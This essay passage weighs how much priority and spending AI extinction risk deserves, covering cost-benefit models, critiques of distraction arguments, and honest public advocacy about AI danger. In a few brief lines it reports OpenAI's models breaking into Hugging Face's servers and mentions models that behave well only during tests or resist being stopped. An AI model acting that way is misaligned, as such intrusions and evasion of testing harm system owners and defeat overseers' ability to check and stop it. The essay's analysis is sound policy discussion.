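The case for the pandemic measures is less uncertain than the case for work on AI. Shulman and Thornley cite an estimate that Covid-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, so measures that made another pandemic of that size slightly less likely would be worthwhile even if no disease could threaten humanity's survival. AI has never caused a comparable disaster, so an official who distrusts every estimate of extinction risk should probably pay for pandemic preparation first, and then for the cheapest and most informative work on AI.

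Shulman and Thornley also see an advantage in the fact that their method doesn't justify every precaution. A government that regarded the loss of all future generations as overwhelmingly bad might pay scientists to abandon slightly risky fields, or build sealed underground colonies, and cut pensions and medical care to fund these projects. Voters would soon remove that government. A policy based on ordinary cost-benefit analysis could last, and they think it would reduce existential risk by almost as much.

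### Jones's estimate of what to spend

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the economist Charles Jones draws a comparison with the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up about 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%. He argues that spending a similar share of GDP to reduce AI risk may be worthwhile if that risk is at least as large. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each American, which is more than a year's GDP per person.

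In Jones's model, people spend a share of their income on safety for ten years, after which the catastrophe either happens or doesn't. The main case assumes that:

- the risk is 1% if nobody spends anything;
- no amount of money could remove more than half of it;
- spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of the removable part;
- future generations count for nothing.

In Jones's model, the best choice is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year on reducing the risk, which lowers it from 1% to 0.67%. Halving either the initial risk or the value of a life reduces the best level of spending to 8.3%, because the model multiplies the two together. Giving some weight to future people, as if they were as numerous as people today, raises it to 29.5%. Jones also ran the model ten million times with randomly chosen inputs. The average answer was 8.1% of GDP, but in a third of the runs the best choice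 was to spend nothing, because the risk was small or spending did little to reduce it.

These percentages are too high for the model's own assumptions. Jones values removing all of the removable risk at 60% of one year's GDP. Spending 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years would total 158% of one year's GDP and remove only two-thirds of that risk. The model seems to count only one year of lost consumption against the lives saved, although the spending would last ten years. If we count all ten years and change nothing else, the best amount to spend on a 1% risk is zero. For a 5% risk, the AI researchers' median answer, it is about 8% of GDP a year.

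How high AI risk should rank depends heavily on the size of the risk, but even more on how much spending would reduce it. On Jones's assumptions, the first $10 billion would lower the risk by only about one in 800,000, which is about 80 times less than Greaves and MacAskill's guess implies. Official values for a life differ by a factor of little more than two. The AI part of Shulman and Thornley's package fails their test on Jones's assumptions but passes easily on Greaves and MacAskill's guess. Governments would therefore learn more from finding out whether safety research works than from refining the value of a life.

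### Thorstad's case that the value is overstated

Thorstad, the philosopher who doubts that AI systems would seek so much power, also thinks people overstate the value of preventing extinction. In *High risk, low reward*, he challenges the claim that humanity's potentially long future makes this work astronomically valuable. Suppose every century of human life has value v, and the risk of extinction is r in every century. If humanity survives this century, the expected value of this century and all later ones is v/r. At a risk of 20% a century, that is only five centuries' worth of value, and at 0.1% it is a thousand.

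Now suppose we remove a fraction f of this century's risk. The chance of survival rises by f × r, so the value of our action is

f × r × v/r = f × v.

Removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth a tenth of a century of human life, whether the risk is 20% or 0.1%. When the risk is higher, there is more to remove, but a later catastrophe is also more likely to kill the people we have saved, and the two effects cancel out. If we remove a fixed 0.1 percentage points instead, doing so is worth half a century when the risk is 0.2% and only a two-hundredth of a century when it is 20%.

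People who think the risk is high now can avoid this result by claiming that the risk will soon fall. They often say that humanity is living through a "time of perils" and will be much safer if it survives. The table shows the value, in centuries of human life, of removing a tenth of this century's risk if the risk is 20% a century during the dangerous period.

| Risk per century afterwards | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
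|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

The value is very large only if the danger ends soon and the risk then becomes tiny. Thorstad doubts that growing wisdom or wealth would bring this about. Technology made the present dangerous, and better technology may make the future more dangerous. But the paper does not address the strongest argument that the danger will end, which many people who worry about AI accept. They believe a well-behaved superintelligence might prevent other disasters.

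*Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad, 2023) examines Bostrom's claim that lowering existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least as much as saving 100 million lives. Bostrom assumes that ten million billion people could live on Earth over the next billion years. Thorstad points out that for humanity to have even a millionth of a percent chance of lasting that long, the risk of extinction must stay below about two in a million in each of ten million centuries, which people today can't arrange.

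The future population may also be much smaller than Bostrom assumes. If birth rates settle at 1.66 children per woman, as some demographers expect, only about 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born. The donor with $4,000 should prefer AI safety to bednets only if more than 25 billion lives are at stake. Adding the eight billion people alive today gives 28 to 38 billion, so AI safety would be the better choice by a narrow margin. Bednets would be better if some other disaster was likely to cut the future short.

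Bentham's Bulldog (2025) replies in *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* that these corrections are too small to matter. The blogger supposes only a 10% chance that humanity could ever become almost immune to extinction, and a 10% chance that nothing else would kill everyone first. That makes preventing extinction 100 times less valuable, but the future might contain 10⁵² happy people. Even with a 0.01% chance of such a future, preventing extinction would still be enormously valuable.

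Thorstad answered in *Epistemics (Part 10)* (2025) that anyone can invent a scenario with huge stakes, such as a dictator torturing everyone for a very long time, and assign it a small probability. In the hopeful scenario, the risk is very high now, falls at least 10,000-fold within a few centuries, and stays low for perhaps a million years. Thorstad wants evidence before giving that combination even a 1% chance. Chappell objected in the comments that people start with different views of what is implausible, and that Thorstad shouldn't treat one set of views as the default.

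Thorstad is right about the vast numbers, because the blogger's reply would also justify funding Goofus, the researcher with almost no chance of preventing a catastrophe. But Chappell is right that the hopeful scenario is more credible than Carol, because there is a specific reason to think superintelligence could make humanity safer. As one of the blogger's readers pointed out, relying on that reason changes the argument, which now requires AI to be both a great danger and the cure for other dangers. People who believe this have a reason to build AI as well as a reason to be careful.

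This dispute matters much more to donors who compare AI safety with bednets than to governments. Shulman and Thornley's argument works even if only people alive today count. If a government could remove a tenth of this century's risk, that would be worth ten years of human life for the whole world in Thorstad's simplest model, which hardly any other public programme could match.

### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

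Some critics think giving AI risk high priority is harmful because it draws attention away from problems such as biased software and faked images. Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct this "distraction argument" roughly as follows.

1. Talk of existential risk increases hype and investment. It lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they argue for regulating themselves, lets companies turn public discussion toward future risks, and leads politicians to write bills about future AI.
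2. If it has these effects, it distracts people from the real harm that AI does today.
3. Therefore it distracts people from that harm.

Swoboda and colleagues find little support for these effects. Investment in generative AI grew almost eightfold in 2023, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT explains both the investment and much of the fear. Executives in many industries are influential even though they usually play down the dangers of their products. Governor Newsom signed several bills on faked images and similar problems in the same month that he vetoed the bill on catastrophic risk.

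They also deny that focusing on one danger must take attention away from another, though they concede there may be some trade-offs. For example, removing biased material from training data helps with discrimination but may do nothing to prevent extinction. A critic could reasonably ask for more evidence, since most of the paper's evidence consists of examples and one of its authors works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk.

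Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested part of the argument in three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. They randomly assigned people to read no headlines or five news headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI's catastrophic risks, its present harms or its benefits. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in writing would not affect the results. Participants then rated what AI could cause. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely various outcomes were and how much those outcomes would matter.

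Headlines about catastrophe made people rate AI as more capable of causing one, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about present harms. In every group, people thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than a catastrophe.

The results were less clear than the paper's title suggests. In the second experiment, people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This difference fell just short of statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing many effects. In the larger third experiment, the rating was 0.11 points higher, which could easily have been chance. Reading about catastrophe may therefore distract people slightly from present harms, but the experiments give little reason to expect a large effect.

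The experiments also measured only what people thought just after reading five headlines, and years of coverage might have a different effect. They are good evidence against the claim that frightening stories make the public stop caring about present harms. They didn't test whether officials, journalists or grant-makers neglect those harms, which is closer to what Lennard and other critics fear. A parliamentary committee has limited time for hearings, so it can't take up two problems at once as easily as a voter can worry about both.

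### Would fixing human failings be enough?

Another argument is that, although AI could be dangerous, AI takeover scenarios do not need much money or attention of their own. Swoboda and colleagues call this the argument from human frailty, where frailty means limits such as carelessness, greed and poor foresight in the people who build, use and regulate technology.

1. AI poses an existential risk only if human frailty plays a part.
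2. If so, people can reduce the risk by reducing the relevant frailties.
3. People already have other good reasons to reduce those frailties.
4. If people can reduce the risk by doing something they should do anyway, they have little need to spend much on scenarios of superintelligence or AI takeover.
5. Therefore they have little need to spend much on those scenarios.

In terms of the three scales, the argument implies that extra work on takeover scenarios would achieve little because ordinary good practice already covers the problem. This is partly true, since independent audits and whistleblower protections help with both biased software and AI systems that escape control. A government can therefore support these measures without deciding which danger is worse.

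But people may have to study takeover scenarios to find out which failings matter. A careful engineer who has never considered that a model might behave well only during tests will not check for that. Swoboda and colleagues also question whether human frailty is always to blame. Several research teams could each act sensibly and still create a danger when somebody combines their results. Someone who blames frailty could count the failure to coordinate as frailty too, but then every technological accident results from frailty, and the claim no longer helps anyone decide what to do.

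Even if human frailty is always involved, people may not be able to reduce it enough. Regulators have tried for centuries to make people less careless and greedy, but their mixed success is not enough to prevent extinction.

### Dividing resources among worldviews

After weighing these arguments, a donor may still be unsure whether to count future generations or how far to trust guesses about safety research. If the donor combines everything into one expected value, all the money tends to go to whatever is favored by the view with the largest numbers, such as concern for trillions of future people, even if the donor gives that view only a 10% chance of being right.

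Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) took a different approach under Karnofsky, who called it worldview diversification. A worldview here is a set of values and beliefs that lead to similar priorities. One might favour helping living people by well-tested methods, and another might favour protecting the long-term future even when the evidence is poor. The foundation gives each plausible worldview a share of the money and tries to spend that share as well as possible by that worldview's standards.

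One reason to split money between worldviews is that the best opportunities run out. Suppose a foundation thinks two worldviews are equally likely to be right, and that under either one, four times as much money does only twice as much good. If it spends everything on one worldview, it has an even chance of achieving all the good it could or none, which averages 50%. If it splits the money evenly, it achieves about 71% whichever worldview is right. Splitting also lets it build expertise in several fields, which will be useful if it later changes its mind.

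The example assumes that doing as well as possible matters equally under both worldviews. Someone who believes in a vast future will deny this, since 1% of what could be achieved for trillions of people may be worth more than everything that could be achieved for the living. If the foundation gives each worldview a protected share, it sets that objection aside without refuting it. It must also decide how large the shares should be and how finely to divide the worldviews. If three versions of concern for the future each get a share and concern for the present gets only one, the foundation has settled much of the question before looking at any evidence.

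Splitting resources among worldviews is most useful to large funders. A researcher choosing a career can't do four jobs well, and someone with $4,000 can reasonably give it all to one charity because other people support different ones. Splitting also works badly when worldviews conflict. A funder might pay both to speed up AI for the sake of medicine and to slow it down, and the two efforts would partly cancel out. A legislature deciding whether to ban superintelligence can't split that decision the way it splits a budget. The two sides would have to bargain, for example by agreeing to strict audits now and a temporary limit that expires on a fixed date unless lawmakers renew it.

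## How should an uncertain danger be argued in public?

Legislatures seldom fund AI safety or restrict AI companies unless somebody persuades them to. Warning the public is therefore also a decision, and it can fail or do harm just as an audit or a ban can. Advocates may lose the public's trust if they raise the alarm about a danger that turns out not to be real, but if they hedge too much about a real one, people may never listen.

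### Szilard, Fermi and the ten percent

In January 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard learned that the German chemist Otto Hahn had split the uranium atom. If splitting atoms released neutrons, these could split more atoms, and the chain reaction might make a bomb possible. Szilard expected a war and wanted physicists to keep the idea from Germany. He asked Isidor Rabi of Columbia University to tell Enrico Fermi, who had thought of the idea independently, to keep it secret. Fermi answered "Nuts!", according to Szilard's reminiscences in *The Intellectual Migration*.

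When Szilard and Rabi asked Fermi what he meant, he said that a chain reaction was a "remote possibility", perhaps ten percent. Rabi replied that ten percent is not remote if we may die of it. He said that if he had pneumonia and a doctor gave him those odds of dying, he would get excited.

Szilard recalled that both he and Fermi wanted to be conservative. Fermi thought this meant playing down the possibility of a chain reaction, while Szilard thought it meant assuming that the reaction would work and taking precautions. They could have agreed that the chance was ten percent and still disagreed about secrecy. By the formula for false and missed alarms, a ten percent chance justifies secrecy if helping Germany toward a bomb would be more than nine times as bad as holding back some papers unnecessarily.

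Szilard borrowed $2,000, rented a gram of radium and, with Walter Zinn, detected the neutrons in one afternoon in March. Fermi's group found them too. Both groups sent papers to a journal but asked it to delay publication. Fermi opposed secrecy but agreed to follow the majority. Then a French group published the same discovery. Szilard still wanted to wait, but the head of Columbia's physics department decided to publish, partly because Rabi mistakenly thought the results had already leaked.

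Secrecy worked better the next time, in 1940, when Fermi measured how strongly graphite absorbs neutrons and Columbia did not publish the figure. The German physicist Walther Bothe then got a value more than twice as high, probably because of impurities, and wrongly concluded that graphite would not work in a reactor. If Fermi's figure had been published, Bothe might have noticed the mistake.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares retell the "Nuts!" exchange on their book's website, in *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*. The exchange shows how someone can call a serious risk "remote", but it is an awkward precedent for a public campaign, because Szilard's precaution was to keep quiet in public and warn officials privately. Fermi described the possibilities to the US Navy in what Szilard called "his cautious way", and nothing came of it. Szilard then drafted a letter for Albert Einstein to sign. It reached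 President Roosevelt in October 1939, and he appointed a committee that was the first step toward the American bomb. The warning about a German bomb therefore helped the United States build one, although Germany never came close to doing so.

### Schneider's double ethical bind

In a 1989 magazine interview, the climate scientist Stephen Schneider said that scientists promise to tell the whole truth, including every doubt, but as human beings they also want to prevent harm. To get the media coverage this requires, he said, they have to offer "scary scenarios" and make "little mention of any doubts". Schneider called this a "double ethical bind". He said each scientist had to find a balance between being effective and being honest, and he hoped that meant "being both".

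Critics often left out that last sentence. ClimateSight's *The Schneider Quote* (2009) describes how an editorial in a Detroit newspaper made Schneider's attack on soundbites look like support for them. In 1996 the economist Julian Simon went further and attributed the words "Scientists should consider stretching the truth" to Schneider, who had never said them. Simon told the editor about the error after the issue had gone to print.

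In a reply published by the American Physical Society, Schneider said that he disapproved of exaggeration and had been complaining about the media's lack of time for caveats. He recommended that scientists look for metaphors that convey both urgency and uncertainty, and back up their short statements with articles and books that give the details. He also wanted them to tell audiences that "what can happen" and "what are the odds" are scientific questions, while "what to do" is a choice about values.

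The full quotation shows that Schneider wasn't recommending lies. But in it he treats leaving out doubts as necessary to be heard, and he doesn't explain how to be both honest and effective, as he hopes to be. His remedies are more useful. His experience also suggests putting the doubt in the sentence that people will quote, because a journalist can easily cut a caveat from the next paragraph but can't quote "there may be a one-in-ten chance" without including the doubt.

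Schneider returned to the subject in a 2001 talk, reported in *Schneider ponders whether scientists should advocate public policy* (Greene, 2001). He said advocacy "is not cost free" because politicians assume that scientists who take sides are hiding contrary evidence, as politicians themselves do. But if scientists stay out of the debate, less qualified people will explain the science.

### Two ways to warn about AI

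Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* appeared in September 2025. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), the book's main claim is that if people build superhuman AI, they will by default lose control of it. In Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, Alexander guesses that Yudkowsky and Soares's institute, MIRI, puts the chance of AI wiping out humanity at around 95 to 99%. Yudkowsky and Soares want an immediate ban on research that makes AI more capable and, according to Alexander, consider milder measures hopelessly inadequate.

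Yudkowsky and Soares defend their confidence by saying that some outcomes are easy to predict even when the details are impossible to predict. Nobody can work out the path of every molecule in a glass of water, but anyone can predict that the ice cube in it will melt. Quirk, in *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?*, likes this as a starting point but objects that it suggests the certainty of a natural law, which is probably more than even Yudkowsky and Soares have. Another problem is that people are sure about ice cubes because they have seen many melt, but nobody has seen a superintelligence.

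In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Dario Amodei of Anthropic asks people to avoid "doomerism", admit uncertainty and intervene "as surgically as possible". He describes ways AI could destroy humanity, but says he doesn't mean that any of them is certain or even likely. Amodei thinks a credible risk is enough reason for Anthropic to make significant sacrifices itself. Laws also burden people who don't believe in the danger and may be right, so he would begin with transparency laws and add stronger rules only if stronger evidence appears.

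Amodei defines doomerism partly as the belief that doom is inevitable. That doesn't describe *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which says that doom will follow if superintelligence is built, but that people can still choose not to build it.

If Yudkowsky and Soares are wrong and governments do what they ask, people may go without cures and other benefits for decades. If Amodei is wrong because the danger is greater than he thinks, the world will have used its remaining time on disclosure rules. Amodei hedged most of his essay and left himself room to ask for more as evidence arrived, which he did in September when he published his own plan for slowing down. But the essay had also said, without hedging, that stopping or even substantially slowing AI is "fundamentally untenable", and officials who believed this had no reason to try.

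Amodei also runs a company that would lose a great deal from a halt. Quartz described the essay as a warning from "a podium built out of venture capital". His stake in the outcome is a reason to check his claim that nobody can stop, but it doesn't show the claim is false.

Alexander notes that each camp sincerely believes its message and also thinks it is better public relations. Soares argues for bluntness in MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025). He had advised the drafters of California's 2024 AI bill to say openly that AI could cause extinction. After the governor vetoed the bill, one drafter concluded that it had been slightly too controversial. Soares thought it had been too timid, because politicians talked about competition with China and protecting big companies, as if AI were an ordinary industry. He asks why the bill's supporters were requesting annual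 reports if they really thought everyone might die.

Soares admits that the veto fits both explanations. His better evidence is the reaction to the book before it came out. He and Yudkowsky approached about seven national security professionals, and five praised it strongly. But most elected officials and most people who work in AI declined to comment, and people who agree to endorse a book are a poor guide to how voters will respond.

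### How a warning can do harm

A failed prediction damages a confident forecaster's credibility much more than a cautious one's. Suppose a listener thinks it equally likely that a forecaster's probabilities are accurate and that the forecaster is a crank whose predicted disasters happen 1% of the time. A predicted disaster then fails to happen. If the forecaster had given it a 95% chance, the listener should now think there is only about a 5% chance that the forecaster is accurate (0.05 / (0.05 + 0.99) ≈ 0.05). If the forecaster had said 10%, that chance would still be about 48%. Someone who believes 95% therefore has good reason to check that number carefully, but not to say 10%, which would be a lie.

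Yudkowsky has already made one failed prediction of doom. *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review* (Shariatmadari, 2025) recalls that he once said nanotechnology would destroy humanity "no later than 2010", but fairly adds that a serial doom-monger can still be right. The main prediction in Yudkowsky's book is harder to check, because it applies only once somebody builds a superintelligence, and if it is correct, nobody will survive to confirm it. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) makes this kind of complaint about the book.

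False alarms can harm people if governments act on them. Alexander's example is the fear of overpopulation, which led to the forced sterilisation of millions of people. He blames the violence of the response rather than the attempt to prepare. His example of dismissing a real danger is early 2020, when the media kept calling a Covid pandemic "speculative" and the United States was unprepared when the virus arrived.

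Bad arguments can also discredit good ones, since listeners who refute one argument may assume the others are no better. Amodei thinks this happened in 2023 and 2024, when some of the least sensible voices became prominent, called for extreme measures without enough evidence, and provoked a backlash. He offers no data for this. *Do Words Matter?* (2026) cites research showing that a radical group can sometimes help a moderate one by making it look more reasonable in comparison. But it notes that people often read about a single protest with no moderate group to compare it with.

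Another danger is fatalism. Nielsen grew frustrated with the phrase "probability of doom" after hearing people at AI companies use it as though their own choices could not change the outcome. He also sees a kind of hubris in pessimists who confuse "my friends and I don't know a solution" with "there is no solution". In the 1970s many people felt doomed by population growth, but cities, birth control and better food production then made it much less frightening. In *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, Kraus (2025) recalls that Yudkowsky announced a strategy of "death with dignity" on April Fools' Day 2022, in a post that was only ostensibly a joke. Readers who took the post seriously might reasonably have given up.

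Some evidence from climate campaigns suggests that hope works better. Stanford researchers tested 17 kinds of message on 31,324 Americans and found that positive ones most encouraged collective action, according to The Stanford Daily's *Collective climate action is driven by positive messaging, Stanford research finds* (2026). This may not carry over to AI, because climate campaigners can point to solar panels and falling prices, while AI campaigners have no equally familiar solution.

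Warnings about AI's power can also make people want it. Amodei compares advanced AI to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" that might be able to take over the world, and calls AI a "glittering prize". Partly for that reason, he wants democracies to stay ahead of authoritarian states. J.D. Vance, the American vice president, was asked about a possible pause shortly after reading *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's scenario. He said he didn't know, because China might not pause and Americans might end up "enslaved" to Chinese-controlled AI. Soares was encouraged that Vance was thinking about the real issues, but some of Soares's friends thought Vance seemed intent on racing.

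Warning about AI can encourage people to build it faster. Advocates can't avoid this by leaving out AI's power, because the danger and the benefits come from the same abilities. In 1939, a warning about the atomic bomb was also a reason to build one, because a bomb does what its owner wants. If nobody can control a superintelligence, winning the race to build it is worthless. But an official who believes that AI will be immensely powerful, and doesn't believe that it could be uncontrollable, has a strong reason to speed up.

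### What the message tests show

Randomised tests of AI warnings are still rare. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes one by Social Change Lab, a British research group. In March 2026 the Lab randomly assigned 3,467 British adults to material about different AI harms and measured their willingness to act. The post argues that campaigners should not open with extinction, because that message has not resonated. Hoes and Gilardi's headlines did change what people thought AI could cause, so a warning may change people's beliefs without moving them to act.

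Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people. Existential risk was the weakest theme in every demographic group, and threats to jobs and children were the strongest. The researchers suggest this is because people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and engage less with dangers unconnected to their own lives. The 1983 television film *The Day After*, about nuclear war, is a counterexample, since it did influence the public. They attribute its influence to memories of Hiroshima and the bombed cities of the Second World War, which is plausible but is an explanation after the fact.

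The campaign research firm Engagious held focus groups in July and August 2026 in which conservative and liberal men and women rated messages moment by moment. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) recommends starting with current problems such as jobs and harm to children, then discussing the Hugging Face break-in, and ending with future catastrophes. The groups were not randomised, so they are better for finding a promising message than for measuring its effect.

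These results don't refute Soares, who was mostly describing officials and prominent people. A senator's adviser may respond well to a blunt argument that doesn't persuade most voters.

Polls show that Americans are uneasy about AI, but the size of the majority depends on the question. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* is both the title and the main finding of AP-NORC's October 2026 poll. The AI Policy Institute, which studies and campaigns on AI risk, surveyed 1,007 likely voters in June, and its *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026) found that most preferred safety measures to either a ban or leaving companies alone. Support for oversight ranged from 59% to 78% depending on the wording, according to the institute's *The AI Safety Majority*, and 86% wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems. An off switch is easy to support when nobody mentions its drawbacks.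 An advocate who quotes only the 78% misleads people, even though the figure is accurate.

People can also worry about AI without treating it as urgent. Trippenbach and colleagues found that AI ranked below war, climate change and unemployment in a June 2025 survey of about 10,000 people in five countries. The survey took place a year before the 2026 break-ins, so the ranking may have changed.

Trippenbach and colleagues want campaigners to use everyday concerns to build support for broader measures against AI risk. They discuss the suicide of a teenager who had confided in a chatbot, and acknowledge that such a story may lead people to think these deaths are more common than they are. They recommend using such stories anyway, which is another case of Schneider's bind. A campaigner can honestly begin with children if the proposed law would protect them, but if the law is about superintelligence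 and would do nothing for children, the parents who supported it will have good reason to feel deceived.

### Rules for an honest advocate

People who warn about AI should say how sure they are and what their estimate depends on. "A 20% chance of catastrophe if companies continue as they are, and 5% if governments require independent audits" is much more useful than "20%". It tells listeners how the speaker thinks they could reduce the risk, so the warning is less likely to sound fatalistic. General admissions of uncertainty are easier to make and less informative. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) examined a pilot sample of ten papers. Nine discussed their limitations seriously, but none cited an independent check of its central claim.

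Advocates should also be honest about which claims are observations and which are inferences, so that listeners can easily accept the observations and reject the inferences. For example, it is a fact that OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's servers, but it is an inference that a more capable model would do something similar and resist being stopped. Whether the danger justifies delaying new medicines is a judgement about values.

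It also helps to say in advance what would change one's mind. Soares and the drafter of the California bill couldn't learn much from the veto because neither had predicted what a veto would show. Amodei says the search for evidence of danger must also be able to turn up evidence of safety. For instance, an advocate could promise to halve their estimate of the danger if outside auditors with full access found no unauthorised break-ins in a million long tasks. Sceptics should likewise name an incident that would make them support restrictions.

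Finally, the demand should match the strength of the case. Navaie argues that the evidence for a safety claim should be stronger when a mistake would be more severe and harder to reverse. The same standard is reasonable for a call to halt a technology for decades. Yudkowsky and Soares make a demand that fits their claim, since near-certain extinction would justify a halt if they are right. Amodei's demand also fits his claim, because he claims less and asks for less. Demanding too little is also a mistake. For example, someone might believe that extinction is nearly certain but ask only for annual reports because that sounds more respectable. Officials who later discover the real aim may stop trusting the reports too.
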